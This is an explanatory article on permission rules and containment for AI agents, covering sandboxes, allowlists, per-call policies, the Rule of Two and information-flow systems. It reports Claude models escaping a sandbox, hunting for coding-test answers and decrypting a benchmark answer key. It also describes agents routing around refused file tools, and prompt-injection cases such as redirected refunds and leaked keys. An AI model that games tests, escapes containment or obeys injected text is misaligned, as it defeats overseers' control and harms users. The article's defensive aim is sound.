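# Permission limits and environmental containment for autonomous AI agents

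## What permissions and containment each limit

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it finishes a task. Companies use agents to write software, handle email and query databases, all of which require access that could lead to damage through a mistake or an attack. Permissions and containment both limit that damage. Permissions are rules or approvals that determine whether a given identity may take a given action on a given resource. Containment restricts the agent's environment to limit what any action can reach, whatever the agent intends. Many products combine the two, and the people who build and study agents disagree about which to rely on more.

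### One tool call, from request to effect

In an example from *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a service keeps crashing and to fix it. The program that runs the model, usually called the runtime or harness, puts this request into a list of messages, along with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The model returns structured text. If the text contains a tool call, a request for one action such as reading a file or running a command, the runtime extracts the tool's name and arguments, carries out the action, appends the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

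The model produces text, and another program acts on it. The model therefore never accesses the disk or the network directly, and its output can be checked before the program acts.

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tries to run the shell command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the runtime first compares the command with the developer's rules. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, it checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the developer, then allow rules. The first matching rule applies, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If no rule covers the command and the product is in manual mode, the developer sees a dialog with the command and a short description. The developer can run the command, run it and stop being asked about commands of that form, hand decisions over to an automatic classifier, or refuse. The second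 option saves an allow rule that also covers future sessions in the same repository.

The permission check ends once the developer approves `npm test` and the process starts. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whatever the model outputs runs by default with the full authority of the host user. The tests can therefore access the developer's files and login keys. The developer has approved only the text of the command, which runs whatever script the project defines. Its side effects, the changes the process makes to the world outside the agent's reasoning, depend on code that the developer may never have read.

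A sandbox, an isolated place to run code, changes this last step. Claude Code has one for shell commands, though it is off by default. According to Anthropic's sandbox guide, once a developer turns it on, the operating system lets the test process, and everything that process starts, write only to the project directory, a temporary directory and any others the developer has added. The process also loses direct network access. By default, a sandboxed command can still read most of the computer, including credential files. The tests in the example could therefore read the developer's keys but would have trouble sending them anywhere.

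Even then, the sandbox covers only part of the agent. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow permission rules instead. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for the university's staff and students, warns that restricting one of these two paths to a file does not automatically restrict the other.

### The forms that permissions and containment take

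Some permissions depend on an agent's role. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a design with five tiers of agents, each with its own list of tools. The lowest tier can read and search, the next can also write inside declared directories, and the highest has no restrictions. Other permissions are set by a scoped token, which is a credential that works only for certain operations, or by an allowlist, which names what an agent may do and excludes everything else. Permissions can also take the form of prompts that ask a person for approval.

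A product can rely on such checks alone. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes one, Mistral Vibe, that sets each tool to "always", "ask" or "never", matches file paths against patterns and approves common read-only commands automatically. Writing to a sensitive file, such as one that holds passwords, requires approval even under a permissive profile. But Mistral Vibe has no operating-system sandbox to limit what a command does after it passes these checks.

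Containment can be as light as a restricted process on the developer's own machine or as heavy as a virtual machine with its own operating system, with containers in between. Egress control limits which outside destinations the sandbox can contact and what requests it can send them. A designer can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the version-control program inside the sandbox holds only a scoped token. A proxy outside checks the request, for instance that it changes only the configured branch, and then attaches the real credential. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that no user, model or attacker can extract a credential from a sandbox that never held it. All these measures aim to cap the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with everything it can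 reach.

Permissions and containment overlap, most plainly in a network allowlist. The list of domains the agent may contact is a permission, and the environment enforces it. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents under restrictions, routes all outgoing traffic through a local proxy and uses a firewall rule to reject anything that tries to bypass it, including traffic from child processes. Before each agent starts, automatic probes try to get past the block and confirm that permitted operations still work.

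In Claude Code, permission rules can also loosen the sandbox. When a developer adds an allow rule for a domain in the web-fetching tool, the domain also joins the sandbox's network allowlist. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. Unless the developer has turned this option off, an allow rule that matches the command approves the second attempt without a prompt, so a rule saved to avoid prompts can also remove the containment for that command.

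An entry on the allowlist also grants more than a connection to a domain, because the agent gains every function that the domain offers. The entry creates an allowed path, which is a connection that the designer leaves open so that the agent can do its work. Anthropic used to treat its own list as a filter on destinations, but for this reason it now regards each entry as a grant of capability.

### What is limited, who enforces it, and whether the agent has a say

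Because the labels overlap, it helps to ask the same questions about each control. UT Austin's course *Permissions and sandboxing* uses two: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, describes a separate setting for each. The sandbox mode determines what commands can technically do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop for consent. When comparing designs, it matters at least as much whether the agent can influence the answers.

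| Control | What it limits | Who enforces it | How the agent can affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | What the model tends to do | Nobody outside the model | The model may not follow it |
| Permission rule | Tool calls that match a pattern | The runtime | By wording the action differently or using another tool |
| Approval | One requested action | A person or a reviewing model | By what it requests and how it explains the request |
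| Sandbox | What a running process can reach | The operating system or the virtual machine's host | Through a flaw, or an exception that someone grants |
| Network allowlist | Outside destinations | A proxy and a firewall | By what it sends along an allowed path |

A permission rule checks a description of an action before the action happens. Anthropic acknowledges that a rule about a command matches the text the model writes and is not a security boundary around the program named in that text. A rule that bars the file-reading tool from a directory does not stop a script from opening the same files itself. A sandbox restricts the running process, so its limits apply however the command is worded.

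Li and colleagues evaluate enforcement with a test from a 1972 computer-security study by James Anderson. A mechanism that guards access should be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering by the program it governs, and simple enough to verify. In their audit, a sandbox on the host machine meets all three criteria, while rules in the prompt meet none. Prompt rules fail because they reach the model as text, in the same input as the untrusted data they are supposed to control.

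Moving a check out of the model is not enough if the check covers only one tool. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI and found that checks on file paths applied to individual tools, not to the whole process. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked a write outside the project folder, but in all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had refused. Five runs is a small sample, and the experiments tested which actions the checks cover, not how often attacks succeed. But scripted runs, in which the model made no choices, showed the same gap in all three products when they ran in the mode that bypasses permissions. In their ordinary modes, Codex CLI had a sandbox in the operating system's kernel to stop such a write, and Claude Code had an approval prompt.

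An agent may also be able to influence the controls that limit it. When Claude Code and Codex CLI use a model to review approvals, that model reads the text of the action, and Codex CLI's reviewer also reads the agent's justification. In Li and colleagues' experiments, all three agents could write to their own settings files when permissions were bypassed, but the experiments did not test whether the changes would take effect. An agent that could rewrite its own rules could use rights that nobody granted it for the task, which is called privilege escalation. To prevent this, Claude Code's sandbox blocks sandboxed commands from writing to such files.

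According to OpenAI, influence is a concern even without an attacker, because developers optimize the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. Codex's automatic review therefore gives the approval decision to a separate agent with a narrower job.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by source. One is the user, who may intend harm or may be careless, for example by running a destructive command without understanding it or telling the agent to get past an annoying check.

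The model can also take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognize a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. In these cases, the model was pursuing its goal in a way its developers did not want, with no attacker involved. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but find more unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

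The remaining source is an outside attacker. Besides ordinary attacks on the software around the model, an attacker can use prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In the crash example, the instructions might be in an error message or a software library's documentation. *SoK* (2025), a survey of mismatches between trust and authorization in agents, gives the example of an agent with permission to read email. Depending on the text it has just read, the agent can use the same permission to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Security researchers call the general pattern the confused deputy, in which someone who lacks certain rights gets a program that legitimately has them to use them.

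The source of harm affects which control can help. An approval prompt relies on the user's judgment, so it is weak protection against a careless user and none against a malicious one. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes has little to detect when the user typed the harmful instruction. Containment works the same way in every case, because the agent cannot reach files outside the boundary, whoever asked for them. But containment does not separate good work from bad inside the boundary, so an agent that can edit a project can also ruin it.

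### Two older ideas and what an agent changes

Both approaches are about fifty years old. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The program could use storage, by writing to a file the owner can read. It could use what Lampson called a legitimate channel, by hiding information in the bill for its services. It could also use a covert channel, which nobody designed to carry information, by varying the load on the machine in a pattern another program could detect.

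Total isolation, which bars a program from calling any other program, would stop every leak. Lampson judged it quite impractical because it rules out even calls to the operating system. His alternative was to confine or trust every program that the confined one calls, and to let the customer determine what goes into the remaining channels. Where that is too burdensome, a fallback is to cap how much leaks. Today's allowed paths are legitimate channels in Lampson's sense, and agents need them too. Anthropic's desktop agent, for example, does not work unless it can contact Anthropic's servers. Containment for agents has a wider aim than Lampson's because it must also prevent damage such as deleted files. But he aimed to confine an arbitrary program, and a method that does this does not depend on knowing what the program will do.

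*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, says that every program and every user should hold only the privileges necessary to complete the job. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. To apply it, someone must know what the job requires. The paper also calls for systems to check every access to every object and to refuse access unless someone has given a reason to grant it.

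An engineer can inspect an ordinary program's code before it runs and list the files and connections it needs. An agent has no fixed code to examine beforehand. It composes its steps as it goes, from the request and from whatever it reads on the way. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) puts it, "there is no program", because the model stands in for all possible programs at once. *SoK* goes further and equates predicting an agent's sensitive actions with the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop and which no general procedure can solve. This can't explain why agents are harder to restrict, because the same theorem applies to ordinary programs, which engineers still manage to restrict.

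Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

A policy that lets the agent only read the source code and run the tests is too narrow for the crashing service. Once the agent starts work, it finds that the crash happens only in production and that the evidence is in a log file outside the project. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* argues that no policy written at the outset could realistically list every log, network address and diagnostic that such a task might require. But if the policy can change while the agent works, the material the agent reads can influence the change, and some of that material may come from an attacker.

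## The case for precise permissions

Supporters of precise permissions accept that it is hard to write a policy for work that changes as it goes along, but they argue that much of an agent's work leaves no alternative. An agent that handles email, payments or customer records acts in remote services that it is allowed to reach and has credentials for. Suppose a customer-service agent refunds $38 to a customer whose lamp arrived broken, then refunds another $38 to a stranger's card. A sandbox has no basis for blocking only the second refund, because both requests go to an approved payment service with a valid credential, and neither changes anything on the agent's own machine. To tell them apart, a control needs information about the order, the customer and the task. A proxy could open each request and compare it with the order, but it would then be making an authorization decision, which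 is what supporters of precise permissions call for.

### Valid credentials and unauthorized actions

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, gives an example that involves no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to pay for a renewal to keep the invoices moving. The company's rules may permit both the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would recognize a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because the payment fits none of its programmed rules, but the agent may infer that the payment is part of its task.

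OAuth, the usual web standard for letting a program act on a person's account without the password, makes such mistakes easy because it grants access by type of action. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers. It isn't told that the user meant a single payment of $100 to Bob.

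Narrower grants are only a limited solution. A bank could offer permission to transfer up to $500, but that would allow a $499 payment when the user agreed only to $100. A separate grant for every combination of recipient, amount and date would be unmanageable. Some amounts are also unknown when the task begins, such as "a quarter of my Citi balance", which depends on the balance Citi reports.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that the decision whether to authorize a tool call should be made at the time of the call. A valid credential can show which agent sent a request, but the service also needs to know whose authority the agent is using, for what task, and how that authority reached it. The paper traces authority from the user through the organization that runs the agent to the agent, any sub-agents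 and the service. In a well-designed system, authority can only shrink as it passes along this chain.

### From a task to a decision on each call

For each task, a person or a language model writes a policy listing the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may give them. Before each call runs, ordinary code outside the agent's model checks it against the policy. This code produces the same result for the same call and policy, whatever the agent has just read. A call that passes runs with a short-lived credential that covers only that action on that resource. A person first reviews a few actions with large or irreversible effects.

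For the broken lamp, which cost $38 and came in order 4417, a small policy might look like this:

```
allow   read_order     if order = 4417
allow   issue_refund   if order = 4417
                       and amount <= 38.00
                       and pay_to = original card
ask     issue_refund   if order = 4417
                       and 38.00 < amount <= 100.00
                       and pay_to = original card
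allow   send_email     if to = address on order 4417
refuse  everything else
```

The agent reads the order and requests a refund of $38.00 on order 4417 to the original card. The checking code finds the rules for `issue_refund`, confirms that the call meets all three conditions of the first rule, and allows it. To add $20 for the customer's trouble, the agent would need a supervisor's approval.

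Now suppose the customer's message contains a hidden instruction to send the money to a different card, and the agent follows it. The order and the amount still match, but the card does not, so no rule permits the call and the code refuses it. The code does not need to detect the attack. It would refuse the same call if the agent had misread the card number.

However, each rule in the policy checks only one call at a time, so the policy would also allow a second refund of $38 to the same card, or even a tenth, though the payment service might block them. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many calls among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

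Credentials can enforce the same limits in the remote service. OpenAI describes a token that represents the task and ties the task to the agent's runtime and the person who started it. The runtime exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for one resource and action, so a company can refuse access before any usable credential exists. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential that the system never issued. This is true, but the agent could still use credentials it finds elsewhere, for example in a file on a developer's computer.

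### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system of this kind, called *Progent*. A Progent policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list or match text against a pattern. Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule covers. A rule also specifies whether, after a refusal, the agent stops, the user decides, or the agent receives an error message and continues with the rest of the task. An organization can add fixed rules that no task policy can override, a form of mandatory access control.

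In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the requests in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". The initial policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. A language model proposes a wider policy that adds tools for reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent obeys and calls the email-sending tool, but Progent blocks the call because no rule allows it. The agent then posts the summary.

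Alice's request and the attacker's both reach the agent as text in an email, and both would require new rights. Progent compares the old policy with the proposed one using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, rather than relying on a model to tell the requests apart. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when *A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*, meaning that it allows nothing the old one did not. Any other update needs approval, either from a person or under a rule that a person has set, so the agent's rights cannot grow without it. In the tests on AgentDojo, described below, only 6% of updates needed approval. The guarantee covers only growth, so an initial policy that is too broad stays too broad until an update narrows it.

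Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two sets of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies. Without protection, 39.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 70.3% on ASB. Progent reduced these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%. With only the initial policy and no updates, the rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%.

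In these runs, a simulated careless user approved every request for wider rights. The low figures are therefore due to how well GPT-4o wrote policies and resisted the injected text, not to the formal guarantee. The choice of model matters. In an earlier version of the paper, policy updates raised attack success on AgentDojo from 3.2% to 8.1% when GPT-4o mini wrote the policies, because the weaker model granted rights that the attacks needed.

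The same earlier version reports task completion on AgentDojo. Without attacks, the agent completed 79.4% of tasks unprotected and 76.3% with Progent. Under attack, Progent raised completion from 53.4% to 61.2%. In the Slack tasks without attacks, policy updates raised completion from 61.9% to 90.5%, since many of the necessary steps do not appear in the user's request. Progent also made tasks slower, with the agent itself accounting for 4.5 of the 13.25 seconds an average task took.

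Other researchers have measured higher attack success with Progent on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that 24 of 629 attacks succeeded, or 3.8%, and that the agent completed 60.8% of tasks when it wasn't under attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks automatically, found a 3.6% success rate with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Kairos* (2026) reports average rates of 11.5% and 5.4% for two agents. The models and configurations varied, and *SecureClaw* and *Kairos* both present rival defenses, so their researchers had less reason to optimize Progent. Still, 1.0% looks like a favorable result, and it is safer to assume that several attacks in a hundred get through. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents another rival, attributes Progent's lower task completion to a structural limit of allowlists, which do block any useful step that their writers didn't foresee.

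Some attacks use only permitted calls. For example, an attacker might plant a review that leads an AI travel agent to book the attacker's hotel, where both the booking and its arguments are permitted. Shi and colleagues treat such attacks as outside Progent's scope and removed two of them from the AgentDojo tests.

### Refunds and other business rules

Progent's tests measure resistance to injected instructions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) tests whether code can also enforce a company's ordinary rules without interfering with the agent's work. It uses FORGE, a program that records an agent's messages, tool calls and results and checks each new action against rules about that record. One rule blocks a flight cancellation unless the customer's reason qualifies. The retail rules track how the customer originally paid for each order. A similar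 rule could refuse the second lamp refund, because the first would be on record.

The evaluation of FORGE used τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with hundreds of lines of written rules on bookings, cancellations, refunds and payments. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as agents, and each had the written rules in its prompt whether or not FORGE was running. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The airline gains were concentrated in the combinations of task and model where FORGE had blocked an action, where success rose by 31.1 percentage points. A typical FORGE decision took less than a millisecond.

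Precise rules can therefore make an agent better at its job when the job already has a rulebook. Palumbo and colleagues' rules interfered more with ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, where requests are more varied. They cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

Sharma and colleagues move the check into the remote service and assume that an attacker may control the agent completely. In one of their tasks, a user asks an agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The bank receives the user's request directly, and its own language model translates it into a short program: look up recent transactions, find the incoming payment of 10.00, and send the same amount to its sender. Ordinary code then works out which transfer the bank should expect. The bank signs the result of the lookup, so the agent cannot swap in another recipient.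 If the agent requests a transfer that does not match the expected one, the bank asks the user.

In tests with 100 clearly worded tasks, this system let every task through and stopped all 634 calls that the researchers had altered to change an amount or recipient, use the wrong tool or skip a condition. But the researchers had reworded some of the tasks to make them clear, and 29 of the 100 were originally too vague to authorize without asking the user. One asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" without naming them. The approach also requires banks and other services to adopt the protocol and run a model that translates requests correctly.

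### Why the policy is hard to write

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* argues that any defense against prompt injection will need least privilege, but that nobody yet has a reliable way to specify it for general agents. Its example is a browser agent that a developer asks to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the developer then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. Starting again with an empty context is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. If it keeps its context, the new policy may depend on text that a stranger wrote on the issue page.

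The user who sets the task may know nothing about security. Most people also hesitate to decide permissions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later.

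It can also be unclear what a rule should refer to. A browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes, but a rule about clicks is a poor way to control whether the agent posts a comment or deletes a project. One research system, ceLLMate, therefore applies its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce. This requires knowing what each request does on each site, and ceLLMate relies on website developers to supply that information.

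Least privilege is worth enforcing despite these difficulties because its absence does so much harm. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* analyzes eleven attacks on real products, six of which involved a violation of least privilege. In one, Claude Code's rules let a network diagnostic command run without approval, and an attacker used an injected instruction to leak secret keys through that command. In another, the coding agent Devin had a tool for sharing test servers that could expose any port, and an attacker used it to open Devin's whole file system to the internet.

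Even a perfect policy of this kind can only allow or deny access. For example, a coding agent may need a secret key to upload finished software to a server. Once the agent has the key, the policy cannot ensure that the agent sends it only to that server. That requires tracking where information flows, which is hard when a language model mixes together everything in its input.

### What OpenAI recommends to companies

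OpenAI advises companies to give an agent only the access and time its task needs, and to require an independent check before it sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. To decide where such checks belong, a company should identify the most serious outcome the agent can cause without a decision by a person or another system. When a legitimate task needs more than the agent's permissions allow, the agent should pause and request a new grant, preferably one that expires.

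The guide recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A payment system should enforce its own thresholds, and a code repository should block unsafe changes itself. A coding agent that fixes a bug can then propose the change but cannot merge it, even if text in the repository has misled the agent. Companies also need separate ways to stop an agent and to revoke its access, because a token that another service already holds may keep working after the task ends.

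In its guide, OpenAI recommends limits on where data can go as well as permissions, because an agent may be allowed to analyze customer records and still send them to the wrong place. It also advises companies to review an agent's abilities together as well as individually, since access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages outside the company can each be acceptable alone but make a leak possible when combined.

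## The case for forbidding dangerous combinations of abilities

OpenAI warns companies about agents that can both access sensitive data and send messages outside. This combination becomes more dangerous when the agent also reads text from strangers, who can then write text that causes a leak. A reviewer who considered each ability separately would probably approve all three, since each has an ordinary use. Some researchers therefore want designers to limit which kinds of abilities an agent has at the same time. This avoids the hardest part of setting precise permissions, which is predicting the records, recipients or amounts a task will need.

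### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Untrusted content lets the attacker instruct the model, private data gives the attacker something to take, and external communication gets it out. The theft needs all three, so removing any one prevents it.

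Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", attributes the problem to the fact that a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell which parts come from its user. External communication includes loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click, because the address can carry stolen text. A single tool can supply all three abilities. One connector for GitHub, a site where developers share code, could read both private projects and reports that any stranger can file, and could publish changes. Willison lists exploits of this type against more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

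The alternative is to detect the malicious text, but Willison considers even a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure, since an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Willison (2025) summarizes in *New prompt injection papers*, is good evidence for his view. In it, 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. Attacks that adapt to each defense beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of the majority had found attack success near zero.

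OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026, removes one of the three abilities by limiting the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison welcomed the feature because its limits do not depend on a model that an attacker might mislead. The limits make ChatGPT less useful, and OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk.

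### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule and broadens it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

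The rule is modeled on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under Chromium guidance quoted by Willison (2025), code may combine any two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, but not all three.

Meta's main addition to Willison's trifecta is "change state" in [C]. The trifecta covers only data theft, but an injected instruction can also make an agent delete a database or transfer money, which does harm even if no data leaks. Willison acknowledged this gap and called Meta's rule the best practical advice available while there are no reliable defenses.

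Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarizes new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. If Email-Bot has all three properties, an attacker could use a spam message to make it collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Limiting it to any two of the properties stops this attack, and each pair does so in a different way.

In the [BC] design, Email-Bot reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. It keeps full access to the inbox and can reply freely, but it cannot help with mail from anyone new, which is much of what people want an email assistant for. It is also still exposed if an attacker takes over a friend's account.

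An [AC] Email-Bot can read anything and write to anyone, but it has no access to the real inbox or any other sensitive system. Meta gives a test environment as an example. An attacker's instruction may work, but it can't reach anything valuable. Because the bot can't access the user's own mail, this design is useful for testing but of little use as an actual email assistant.

The [AB] design keeps the most functionality. Email-Bot can read all incoming mail and the whole inbox, and it can send new messages to trusted recipients on its own, but a person must check its drafts to anyone else. If applied strictly, the rule also stops Email-Bot from deleting or moving mail on its own, because those actions change state.

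Some tasks need all three properties. For these, Meta recommends starting a new session with an empty context or supervising the agent through human approval or another reliable check. A designer can also change which two properties the agent has partway through a session. An agent might begin with [A] and [C] to search the internet, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the text from the internet remains in the agent's context, and the agent could still follow instructions in it.

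Many useful agents fall into this difficult group. The coding agent that investigated a crashing service had to read logs that might contain an attacker's text, access a production system and change code. Meta's design for an internal coding agent keeps [B] and [C] and filters everything the agent reads by author, which is practical only inside an organization that records authorship. Meta acknowledges that some sought-after uses will not fit the rule easily, such as background work in which asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

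### Harm that a permitted pair still allows

Meta's diagram of the rule originally labeled the permitted pairs "safe". Readers objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do damage even without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that the rule is a minimum standard against the worst results of prompt injection. It also clarified that [B] covers every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] may write and communicate freely, but only where it can't affect anything critical to its user.

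This answers the objection by making the rule depend more on [B], since a designer must now decide which systems count as sensitive, and for whom. One of Meta's examples of an [AC] agent is a research assistant that uses a browser with none of the user's logins to fill out forms and send requests to arbitrary web addresses. An injected instruction could not reach the user's accounts, but it could make the assistant post spam on other people's websites. Meta lists spam among the threats that the rule does not address.

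Memory causes a different problem, because the Rule of Two applies to one session at a time. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a company called Acme and save the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The agent reads new outside text only on Monday and makes a payment only on Tuesday, so each session could pass the rule and the attacker would still get the money. The designer could count memory as an untrustworthy input, but then an agent that had once saved a stranger's message would have property [A] in every later session.

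### Labels on data instead of bans on abilities

The rule has these gaps because it classifies whole sessions, while the danger depends on where particular data came from and where it goes. Information-flow control, an approach from the 1970s, tracks the data itself. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) adapts it for AI agents.

Each value *x* carries two labels. The trust label *t(x)* is either T, for trusted, or U, for untrusted. The reader label *R(x)* is the set of people who may read the value. When the agent derives a new value *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine cautiously:

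- *t(z)* = T only if *t(x)* = T and *t(y)* = T
- *R(z)* = *R(x)* ∩ *R(y)*

A summary of ten emails is therefore untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people with permission to read all ten may read the summary.

Now suppose the agent asks to send a message *m* to a set of recipients *D*. Let *c* be everything the model had read when it made the request. Ordinary code outside the model allows the call only if

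*t(c)* = T and *t(D)* = T and *D* ⊆ *R(m)*.

The first two conditions mean that only trusted material influenced the decision to send and the choice of recipients. The last means that every recipient is already allowed to read everything the message draws on. The message itself may contain untrusted text.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarize a supplier's latest email and send the summary to her manager, Ben. The supplier sent the email to both of them, and it contains a hidden instruction to forward Ana's mail to an outside address.

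| Value | Trust label | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The supplier's email | Untrusted | Ana, Ben, the supplier |
| The summary | Untrusted | Ana, Ben, the supplier |

In a simple agent, the model reads the email directly, so *t(c)* = U. The code then blocks the injected request to forward Ana's mail, but it also blocks the summary for Ben, because the model decided to send the summary after reading the same email.

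FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, solves this by storing the email's text under a name such as `email_1` and showing the planning model only that name. The planning model calls a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarize `email_1`, and gets back another name, `summary_1`. It then issues a call to send `summary_1` to Ben. It has read only Ana's request, so *t(c)* = T. Ben's address came from the same request, and Ben is one of the permitted readers, so FIDES allows the call. Only the quarantined model has read the hidden instruction. That model cannot send anything, but the instruction could still make its summary misleading.

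Ana's agent has all three of Meta's properties in this session, and nobody has to approve the message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that any sandbox that permits email would also let an injected instruction leak private data in a plausible message.

If Ana asked the agent to send the summary to a journalist, the reader condition would fail, even though Ana is entitled to share it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a looser rule for outgoing data, which requires either the trust conditions or the reader condition to hold. This lets the user share a document with someone new without letting an attacker who has influenced the agent do the same.

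Some tasks can't be planned without reading the hidden text. To complete everything on a to-do list, for example, the planning model has to read the list. FIDES lets the model open the text, but this makes its context untrusted and restricts what it may do afterward. The planning model can also query the quarantined model and limit the reply to a fixed set of answers. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence over the plan, which a company may decide to accept.

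### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. For Ana's request, the program might look like this:

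```
email   = read_latest_email(sender="supplier")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize this", email)
send_email(to="Ben", body=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each call, a policy (a small function written for that tool) checks these records and allows or denies the call.

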